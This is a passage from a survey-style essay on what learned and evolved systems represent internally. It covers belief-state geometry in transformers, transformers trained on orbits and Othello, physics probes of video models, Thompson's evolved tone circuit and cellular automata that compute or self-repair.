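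In one simple random sequence of 0s and 1s, the symbol after a 0 is always 1, and the symbol after a 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All histories that end in 1 give the same predictions, so they form one state, A. All histories that end in 0 form another, B. The process moves from A to B half the time and otherwise stays in A, and it always returns from B to A. It enters B only from A, so it spends half as much time in B as in A, which is 1/3 of the time in B and 2/3 in A.

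The memory a predictor needs is the average uncertainty about which state the process is in:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

Shalizi and Crutchfield call this quantity statistical complexity. It differs from the new information per symbol. In A the next symbol is a coin toss and carries 1 bit, while in B it is certain and carries no new information. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit.

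Someone who knew only that two thirds of the symbols are 1s would have 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each one, so tracking the state removes about 0.25 bits. The past and future of this process also share only 0.25 bits of information in total, but a predictor has to store 0.92 bits to use it. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the shared information never exceeds the statistical complexity, and they warn against treating the shared information as the amount a process stores.

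They also prove that no other way of grouping histories predicts better than causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. In the example, a predictor that remembers the last two symbols distinguishes histories ending in 01, 10 and 11, each of which occurs a third of the time, so it stores 1.58 bits. It predicts no better than the causal states, because 01 and 11 lead to the same future. Among the groupings that predict equally well, the one that needs the least memory is provably unique, apart from histories with zero probability.

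These results establish what an ideal predictor must distinguish, provided that the statistics of the process do not change over time and are known exactly. They do not establish how a trained network stores those distinctions. Shalizi and Crutchfield themselves observe that neural networks can discover regularities but often represent them "in ways baffling to humans".

### Belief states in transformers

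In the example, the last symbol reveals the state, but in many processes an observer can only assign probabilities to the possible states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol would learn to represent these probabilities.

Their main test process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. According to its published probabilities, at each step it keeps its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. The resulting state then emits its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An ideal observer who knows these rules holds a list η of three probabilities, the belief state, and updates it after each letter x:

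η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer with no information starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). After seeing an A, the observer's belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to about 0.97, whereas a B would give about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

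Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller region near one corner. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. The fractal is a good test because a network is unlikely to produce it for an unrelated reason.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on letters from Mess3. At each position in a sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list, partly by drawing on earlier positions through attention. The network had four layers and 64 numbers per position, and it received the letters without any information about the hidden states. The researchers then ran it on all possible sequences and fitted a linear map from its activations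 a to the ideal observer's beliefs b:

b ≈ Wa + c

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The typical error was therefore a few hundredths, in a triangle with sides of length 1.4.

A linear map from 64 numbers to three can fit some patterns by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran two controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs so that the fractal kept its shape but no longer matched the right sequences, and the best map then sent every activation to the middle of the triangle. When they repeated the analysis during training, the fractal emerged gradually and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

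In Mess3, the probabilities for the next symbol already mirror the beliefs, so the network might represent only those probabilities. A second process, which separates the two, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Somebody who knows where each group of three begins will give even odds for the second bit whether the first was 0 or 1, but the first bit still determines how the third will depend on the second. An observer who also has to work out the positions passes through 36 belief states. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that would be useful only for later predictions.

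For this process, however, no single layer contained the full geometry. It appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, which also gives the linear map more inputs. Someone else built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out the updates. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For a realistic board game, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has.

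Several later studies extend the work. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention helps build the final geometry by moving information around in the space of beliefs. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies sequences whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities. The networks are ordinary software, but their activations matched the quantum description better than a conventional approximation based on the last three symbols. Untrained networks did not show the geometry. The comparison rules out only that approximation, and other conventional descriptions might do better.

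A joint belief about several hidden processes can need many more dimensions than separate beliefs about each one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences of symbols with 432 possible values, each combining the outputs of five hidden processes run in parallel. Nothing in the data showed that each symbol had five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed. The network also represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The main network had only 120 numbers per position, too few for the full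 joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes, so treating them separately loses information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, the transformers later used more dimensions and their predictions improved. This suggests that training favours representing the processes separately at first, even when doing so loses information. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, showed the same tendency less clearly.

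### Predicting orbits and finding gravity

In the belief-state experiments the researchers wrote the hidden process themselves and trained networks on little else. Physics offers a harder case, because the same motion can follow from more than one description. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a force that also explains much else:

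F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

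To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they tested what it learned easily afterwards. They made 100 small datasets in which the correct output depended only on the Newtonian state, which consists of the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities. They trained copies of the network a little further on each dataset, then compared the copies' outputs on new inputs with those of an "oracle" model that received the state directly. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

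They also trained the network to output the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its outputs. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same search on the oracle's outputs found the correct law every time.

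This is good evidence that the network did not have one reusable law of gravity, but weaker evidence that it missed something in its data. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, and a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a heavy sun. The training sequences therefore contained little information about the planet's mass, one of the two masses in Newton's formula, while the oracle was given both.

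Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in the board game Othello. They scored how consistently networks gave the same output for two games that had reached the same board, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal next moves. They conclude that such networks tend to merge boards that allow the same moves. This seems to conflict with the 2024 belief-state experiments, in which a transformer kept apart histories that gave the same next-symbol prediction. But the tests differ, because a linear map can find a distinction in the activations that further training doesn't use. The process in those experiments also had only 36 belief states, far fewer than the number of possible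 Othello boards.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the training set-up, starting with the bins. A network that receives bin numbers must learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear map from the bins' representations to their true positions reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. It would be difficult to calculate a distance from such a map, let alone a force.

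Liu and colleagues then simplified the problem to one planet orbiting a fixed sun and gave the network plain coordinates instead of bins. Small errors now built up from step to step, often sending the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely cured this, and the network then predicted better than the best version with bins. It still did not represent the force precisely. That changed when they limited how many past positions the network could use:

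| Past positions available | Linear map to the force (R²) | Linear map to the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network represented quantities such as the length and width of the ellipse, as Kepler might have done. With two positions, it represented Newton's force. A standard approximation for short time steps Δt shows why two positions are enough:

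r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it. A network that receives only the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately has to compute the third term in some form. The researchers had removed the other ways of solving the task, which makes it less surprising that they found the force in the network's activations. They had also fixed the sun's mass, so the experiment could not show whether a network would learn how the force depends on mass.

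The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description. With one planet and one sun, ellipses and an inverse-square force fit every orbit in the data equally well, so the data cannot determine which description a network should adopt. Liu and colleagues hold that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and speculate that only a network with the underlying law would work in situations unlike its training data.

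The two groups use different criteria for whether a network has found the law. For Vafa and colleagues, it has done so if further training on a small task leads it to treat inputs according to their Newtonian state, and if a single correct formula describes its forces in every sample. Liu and colleagues require that a linear map can recover the force from the network's activations. A network could meet only this second standard if, for instance, it calculated a force for its next prediction but did not use it in a new task. It could also meet the first standard and fail the second, if it stored the force in a form that a linear map cannot read. Neither test checks whether changing the force inside the network would change the predicted orbit accordingly. Liu and colleagues add that a probe can detect only what researchers already know to look for, which limits its use for discovering unknown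 laws.

### Physics learned from video

Researchers can't write down the hidden state of an ordinary video, so they borrow a test from developmental psychology. Infants tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta.

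During training, V-JEPA receives a video with parts masked out. An encoder turns the visible parts into a representation, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the representation of the missing parts. Predicting representations instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. However, the encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same representation for every input, a problem that slow feature analysis solves by fixing the variance. To help prevent this, V-JEPA takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights follow those of the first with a delay.

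The researchers had the model predict the next frames of a video and measured how far its prediction was from the representation of the actual frames. They showed it pairs of nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible, and it passed if the error was larger for the impossible one. Guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, without any training on the task. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had to ask the text models which video was impossible, so the comparison also reflects a difference in method. Both text models date from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about current models.

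The averages combine very different results for different kinds of physics. A smaller V-JEPA model scored 98% on whether an unsupported object should fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It also did significantly better than the untrained networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks. It showed no significant gain on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through one another. The researchers suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that the model's clips of three or four seconds may be too short and its frame rate too low.

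A model trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on the IntPhys properties, and one with only 115 million weights scored above 85%. The type of video mattered more, as a model trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing something, scored close to chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. This holds for the properties on which V-JEPA did well, but it does not show that infants learn them in the same way.

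Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for this knowledge inside V-JEPA 2 (the next version of the model) and VideoMAEv2. They trained a linear probe on each layer to distinguish possible from impossible videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers and jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, although Garrido and colleagues had found that VideoMAEv2's prediction error distinguished the videos at close to chance. A network can evidently contain information about physics that has little effect on how well it predicts pixels.

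Joseph and colleagues also made videos of a single ball with known motion. Probes could recover the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from the layers where the jump occurred. The directions in activation space that encoded the ball's direction of motion were nearly perpendicular to those that encoded whether an event was possible. A network that worked like a video game's physics engine, by contrast, would calculate the direction of motion once and reuse it to make that judgement.

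Both abilities did depend on the same layers. At the depth of the jump, some attention heads, the units that carry information between parts of the video, concentrate on nearby places and moments. The researchers suppressed this local attention and measured what the network lost:

| Local attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
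| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The intervention hardly affected photograph classification, so it did not simply damage the whole network. Losing local attention in time reduced the judgement of physical possibility to near chance but left direction fairly readable, which suggests that the two abilities share only part of their machinery.

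The model's representation of direction was spread across many dimensions. When the researchers changed the activations along a single probe's axis, the direction they read out was still more than 80 degrees from the target, but changing them along dozens of axes brought it within half a degree. They checked the result only by reading the direction out again with probes, so the experiment does not establish that the model's own predictions would follow the change. In the synthetic sequences of 2026, by contrast, two dimensions were enough for each hidden process.

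Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, extended the search to LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates videos. In LTX-Video, V-JEPA and VideoMAE, information about physics was generally weakest in the early layers and easiest to read from the middle to late ones. On pairs of videos with minimal differences, V-JEPA reached 95.0% with a probe that could combine information across time. Linear probes did much worse, so part of the 95.0% may reflect the power of the probe.

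Information about time may be spread across neurons because this helps prediction. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, studied reservoir computers, recurrent networks with fixed internal connections in which only the output weights are trained. They wired 100 units according to a map of connections in the human cortex and used simulated evolution to tune the network's settings for predicting chaotic systems. They then measured how much information a forecast gave about its own next step, minus the sum of what each neuron gave individually. This quantity rose as evolution improved the predictions. When they selected for the quantity instead, the predictions improved too, with occasional setbacks. The measure subtracts information shared by several neurons more than once, so a low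 value is inconclusive. A positive value means that the forecast carries predictive information that no single neuron contains, so inspecting neurons one at a time would miss it.

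## Case reports: evolved circuits and cellular automata

A case report starts from one working system and tries to explain it, whereas the studies described so far mostly start from a theory or from data whose structure the researchers already know. The best-known example in electronics is a circuit that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s and described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

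### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small components (cells) whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours. It can compute a logical function of its inputs, such as AND, and can also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Eighteen bits specify one cell, so 1,800 bits specify a whole circuit.

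The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally time the wave with a clock or with a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

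Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and gave the circuit a score:

fitness ∝ | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz) |

Here i is the output voltage summed over one burst, and each Σ adds up i for five bursts. The next generation kept the best string unchanged. The other 49 strings came from parents that ranked well, usually two per string, with an average of 2.7 random changes per string.

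The absolute-value bars in this score mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the circuit could give its high output to either tone. Thompson chose almost equal values for the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. When he made them exactly equal, small measurement effects rewarded copying, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Earlier experiments had failed with a cruder score, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 and so missed small improvements.

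No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. The best circuits then developed as follows:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high | mostly low |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady low | steady high, with rare spikes |

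The last spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks. The best circuit's behaviour changed along the way rather than steadily refining one approach. At generation 1,100 it held its output almost perfectly at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 it no longer did, and between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped tones.

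During the search, the evolving circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output is nearly always fully high or fully low. Digital design rules keep gates in those two states, but Thompson's search had no such rules, so it could use anything the transistors did.

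### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson first pruned the cells and wires that had no path to the output, which were about half of the total. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp without hurting the circuit's performance. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept the clamp if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, but clamping all of them did visible damage. He checked those cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes. This left 32 cells.

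A few of these 32 cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, so anyone relying on a wiring diagram would have judged them irrelevant. Clamping most of them caused stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping one severely degraded the circuit, even though nothing used the output of its logical function. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

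He also tested the finished circuit outside its training conditions. At about 31°C, the output stayed high for all tones above 4.5 kHz and low for all tones below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around the two training tones. Heating the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooling it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, shifted these limits until one of the training tones produced errors. This fits a circuit whose timing depends only on physical properties such as resistance and delay, which vary with temperature. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

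Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit measured time. They drew it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate and found three parts, A, B and C, that contain feedback loops. When the input is high, certain gates block all the loops in A and B. (An AND gate with one input at 0, for example, blocks a signal because it outputs 0 whatever its other input is.) Within 20 nanoseconds, A and B settle into a state that stays fixed until the input falls. Part C is a single loop that holds the output steady.

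The output changes only just after the input falls. The circuit also responds correctly to a single pulse, although it was never tested on one during evolution. A pulse of 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the faster tone, makes the output high, and one of 500 microseconds makes it low. The circuit responds less than 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends. According to the diagram, nothing happens in the circuit during the pulse, yet its behaviour afterwards depends on how long the pulse was.

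Thompson and Layzell checked this result in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from each loop while the circuit still worked, and none was active. Finally, they built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to measure from outside, and it detected none.

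Next they tried to reproduce the circuit. A software simulation settled into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds, as the diagram predicted, but it never distinguished the two tones, whatever delays and stray capacitances they gave it. A copy made from separate small chips also failed. Both copies had the same logic as the original, so the original probably relied on some physical property of its chip.

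The saved ancestors provided another clue. In the first one that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way after a pulse. Parts B and C turn the differences in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could simulate that step, which depends on precise delays in the signals between the parts. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping those cells.

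They never found out how the pulse's length sets the starting state of part A. They ruled out circuit activity and heating, and guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Engineers usually divide a task among parts with separate roles and limit how the parts can affect one another. Thompson and Layzell argue that an evolved system may have no such division, so it may be impossible to say what each part does. An analyst can still answer more precise questions, such as whether the circuit might run well for a long time and then suddenly fail because of its own dynamics, which brief fitness tests would miss. They judged this highly unlikely, because every high half-cycle returns all the logic to the same fixed state. However, that reasoning does not cover the unidentified effect that stores the pulse length. The tone circuit is only a partial example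 of a system without separate roles, since A, B and C have distinct jobs, although the unconnected cells are harder to fit into such a division.

### An unplanned radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a circuit, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Because of this reward for strong output, some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. One of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

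Thompson's circuit shows that evolution can produce a reliable function from physical effects that digital design deliberately excludes, and that a competent analysis can leave the central effect unexplained. A single circuit can't show how common such circuits are, especially since Thompson and Layzell picked this one as an extreme case and strange results are more likely to attract detailed study. The 20 oscillator runs give a rough success rate, but only for one task on one board.

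### Finding the majority without counting

Simulations avoid the problem of hidden physics and make it practical to repeat an experiment hundreds of times. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das evolved rules for a ring of 149 cells, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update at once by the same rule, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its three neighbours on each side. Seven cells have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 bits, each giving the next state for one pattern.

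The task is to turn every cell to 1 within 298 steps if more than half of the cells start as 1, and to turn every cell to 0 otherwise. An ordinary program would count the 1s, but no cell can do this because its rule covers only seven cells. The obvious rule, which gives each cell the majority state of its own neighbourhood, failed every test because it produces blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s that then stop changing. Mathematicians have proved that no local rule of this kind can be right every time on rings of every size.

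The researchers ran the search 300 times. Each run evolved 100 rules for 100 generations and scored them on starting rows that ranged evenly from nearly all 0s to nearly all 1s. They then tested the results on random rows, which are harder because the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal. All the runs ended in one of three strategies. The table gives the test success of one example of each:

| Strategy | Runs out of 300 | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
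|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 11 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expand a block | 280 | 66% | 52% | 50% |
| Moving boundaries | 9 | 78% | 74% | 73% |

The block-expanding example turns every cell to 1 unless the ring contains at least eight 0s in a row, in which case it expands that block to fill the ring. Long blocks of 0s are more common when 0s are in the majority, so the rule does better than guessing. But a larger ring is likely to contain such a block by chance, so the block is no longer good evidence that 0s are in the majority. Rules of this type typically scored about 90% on the easier training rows, so the training score alone would have made them look much better than they were.

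About 3% of these repeated runs found the strategy that works on larger rings, a frequency that a single case couldn't provide. The figure is specific to this search, though. Crutchfield and colleagues report that other researchers later found such rules more often by adapting the training rows to the rules under test.

### Boundaries that carry the computation

The 128-bit table describes the best rule completely but does not explain how it finds the majority. Pictures of the ring over time help more. After a few steps, the cells form three kinds of region: all 0s (white), all 1s (black) and an alternating checkerboard. Crutchfield and colleagues call these regular domains and describe each with the simplest machine that can recognise it, an approach related to the causal states of the previous section. They then filter out the cells that fit one of these patterns, leaving only the boundaries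 between regions. These boundaries, which they call particles, move at constant speeds and change when they collide.

Where black lies to the left of white, the boundary stays still. Where white lies to the left of black, it splits into two boundaries that move apart at one cell per step, with checkerboard growing between them. Suppose the ring has a white region of 60 cells and a black region of 89. One moving boundary crosses the white region and the other crosses the black region, both towards the same stationary boundary. The first reaches it after 60 steps, and the collision produces a new boundary that moves at three cells per step, with black behind it. This follows the boundary still crossing the black region, which is 120 cells ahead and moves at one cell per step, and catches up 60 steps later. The two cancel out, leaving the whole ring black. If the black region had been the smaller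 one, the same process in mirror image would have left the ring white.

The collisions therefore compare the sizes of two regions, even though each cell's rule depends on at most seven cells. With more than two regions, the process repeats over longer and longer distances.

This description also explains the errors. Sometimes the first few steps create too much black or too much white, so the collisions compare the regions correctly but the final answer is wrong. At other times small regions get cut off from larger ones of the same colour, which happens more often in bigger rings. A rule from another run uses stripes instead of a checkerboard, and its boundaries approach each other at unequal speeds. In one test it started with a majority of 1s and formed a black region of 85 cells beside a white one of 64, but the white region replaced the black one.

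To test whether the boundaries account for the performance, the researchers built a model without cells. It contains only the types of boundary, their speeds, the results of their collisions, and how often each type appears once the regions have formed. For the best rule, it predicted a success rate of 77.5%, the same as the measured rate. For five of the rule's ancestors, the predictions were between 0 and about 6 percentage points too high. The largest error arose because one ancestor produces a long-lasting temporary pattern that the model leaves out. The agreement is good evidence that the automaton computes through the boundaries, but the model does not predict how the regions form from the starting row, because it takes the boundary frequencies from the automaton.

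The ancestors also show how the strategy arose. The checkerboard first appeared in generation 8. It had no role then, since the score did not change when the researchers altered the entries in the rule table that let it spread. By generation 17, removing it reduced success on the test rows from 59.5% to 54%. Biologists use the term exaptation for a feature that acquires a use only after it has appeared. Someone who analysed only the final rule might have assumed that the checkerboard had been useful from the start.

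### Patterns that grow and repair themselves

The majority rules came from random variation and selection, because a table of 0s and 1s does not change smoothly and so has no gradient. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) made gradient descent possible by using continuous numbers and replacing the table with a small neural network. Each cell on a two-dimensional grid holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one marks it as living or empty, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning. At each step, a random half of the cells update. For each of these cells, the network takes in the cell's numbers and how they vary across the surrounding three-by-three square, and outputs a change to each number. All the cells share the same network, which has about 8,000 parameters.

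Training starts with a single living cell, runs the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, and compares the result with a target picture, such as a lizard. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The cells learned to grow the pictures, but the loss did not measure what happened afterwards. When the automata ran for longer, some patterns died out, some kept growing, and some were almost stable.

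The researchers obtained stable patterns by using the results of earlier runs as new starting points, so that the network also had to maintain a finished picture. Some of these networks could partly repair a damaged pattern, although their training had included no deliberate damage. Repair became much more reliable when the researchers erased circular patches during training, and it then extended to rectangular damage, which had not been used in training. The evidence, mostly animations of a few patterns, shows that repair can appear without training for it but does not establish how often this happens.

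Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) presents this work as a revival of the majority experiments. Perhaps the closest descendant is *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020), in which the cells that make up a handwritten digit learn to settle on which digit it is. Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks* applies the idea to physical blocks that determine the shape they form together. Biologists are interested in the self-repair, but Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who studies evolution, cautioned in Quanta Magazine that natural evolution has no target picture.

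The learned rules are much harder to explain than the majority rules. In *Self-Organising Textures*, Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) trained similar automata to produce textures and displayed the unassigned numbers as colours. In a pattern of black and white squares, these numbers changed gradually across each square. The researchers think the cells probably use this gradient as a local coordinate system for setting the size of the squares, though they call this kind of analysis "something of a dark art". They did not alter the gradient to see whether the squares changed, so it remains unclear whether the automaton uses the gradient.

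### A learned rule as a circuit

One response is to train a system whose parts are easier to read. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, replaced the neural network with logic gates. Each gate has two inputs, and its wiring stays fixed. Training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input operations it performs. Gradient descent needs smooth changes, so during training the inputs a and b can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each operation has a smooth version. AND becomes ab, for example, and XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, becomes a + b − 2ab. The gate outputs a weighted average of all 16:

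output = Σ pₖ gₖ(a, b)

Here gₖ is the smooth version of operation k and pₖ is its weight. Suppose a gate has a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on XOR. If both inputs are 1, AND outputs 1 and XOR outputs 0, so the gate outputs 0.6. If the desired output is 1, gradient descent shifts weight towards AND. After training, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted operation, and the result is an ordinary digital circuit.

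The first test was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A cell and its eight neighbours can have only 512 different patterns. The researchers trained the circuit on all of them, and it learned the rule perfectly. Because any larger grid consists of overlapping patterns of this size, we know what the circuit will do on every possible grid. Most learned functions can't be checked this completely. The circuit has 336 active gates, not counting those that merely pass on an input. Even with a complete diagram of them, it isn't obvious how the circuit tells three live neighbours from four.

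A simpler task produced a rule that a person can follow. Starting from random cells, the automaton had to form a checkerboard of two-by-two squares within 20 steps, and the loss depended only on the final picture. The learned circuit had 22 active gates. As Thompson had done with the tone circuit, Miotti and colleagues removed everything with no path to the output, which left five gates. Pruning is more reliable here than in Thompson's circuit because simulated gates influence each other only through their connections.

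The five gates generate the pattern from the bottom left to the top right, although nobody built in a direction. The same rule worked on a grid four times larger when it ran for four times as many steps. When the researchers disabled a large group of cells, the rest of the pattern still formed, and the damaged area filled in correctly once they switched those cells back on.

More irregular pictures needed more gates, with 465 for a grid of coloured stripes and 577 for the outline of a lizard. Miotti and colleagues suggest that more complex targets need larger circuits. However, they compared only three patterns and gave the cells 8 bits of memory for the checkerboard, 64 for the stripes and 128 for the lizard, which may also have affected the gate counts. They report that training on larger tasks remains difficult because it is numerically unstable and needs extensive tuning.

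## Measurements on physical networks that learn by local rules

Thompson needed a computer to score his circuits, and the logic-gate automata needed one to calculate gradients. Some physical networks learn without this help. They consist of simple parts, such as resistors or springs, and each part adjusts itself in response to what happens at its own ends. These networks are easier to analyse than the tone circuit, because physicists can write down their governing equations and work out how much they can infer from a given measurement.

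A resistor network has nodes, each with a voltage, and edges, each with a conductance k that measures how easily current passes through it. The current along an edge is k times the difference in voltage between its ends. When someone fixes the voltages of the input nodes, the other voltages settle until the current into each node equals the current out of it. The voltages of chosen output nodes are the network's answer. Learning means changing the conductances until the answers are right.

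### Coupled learning

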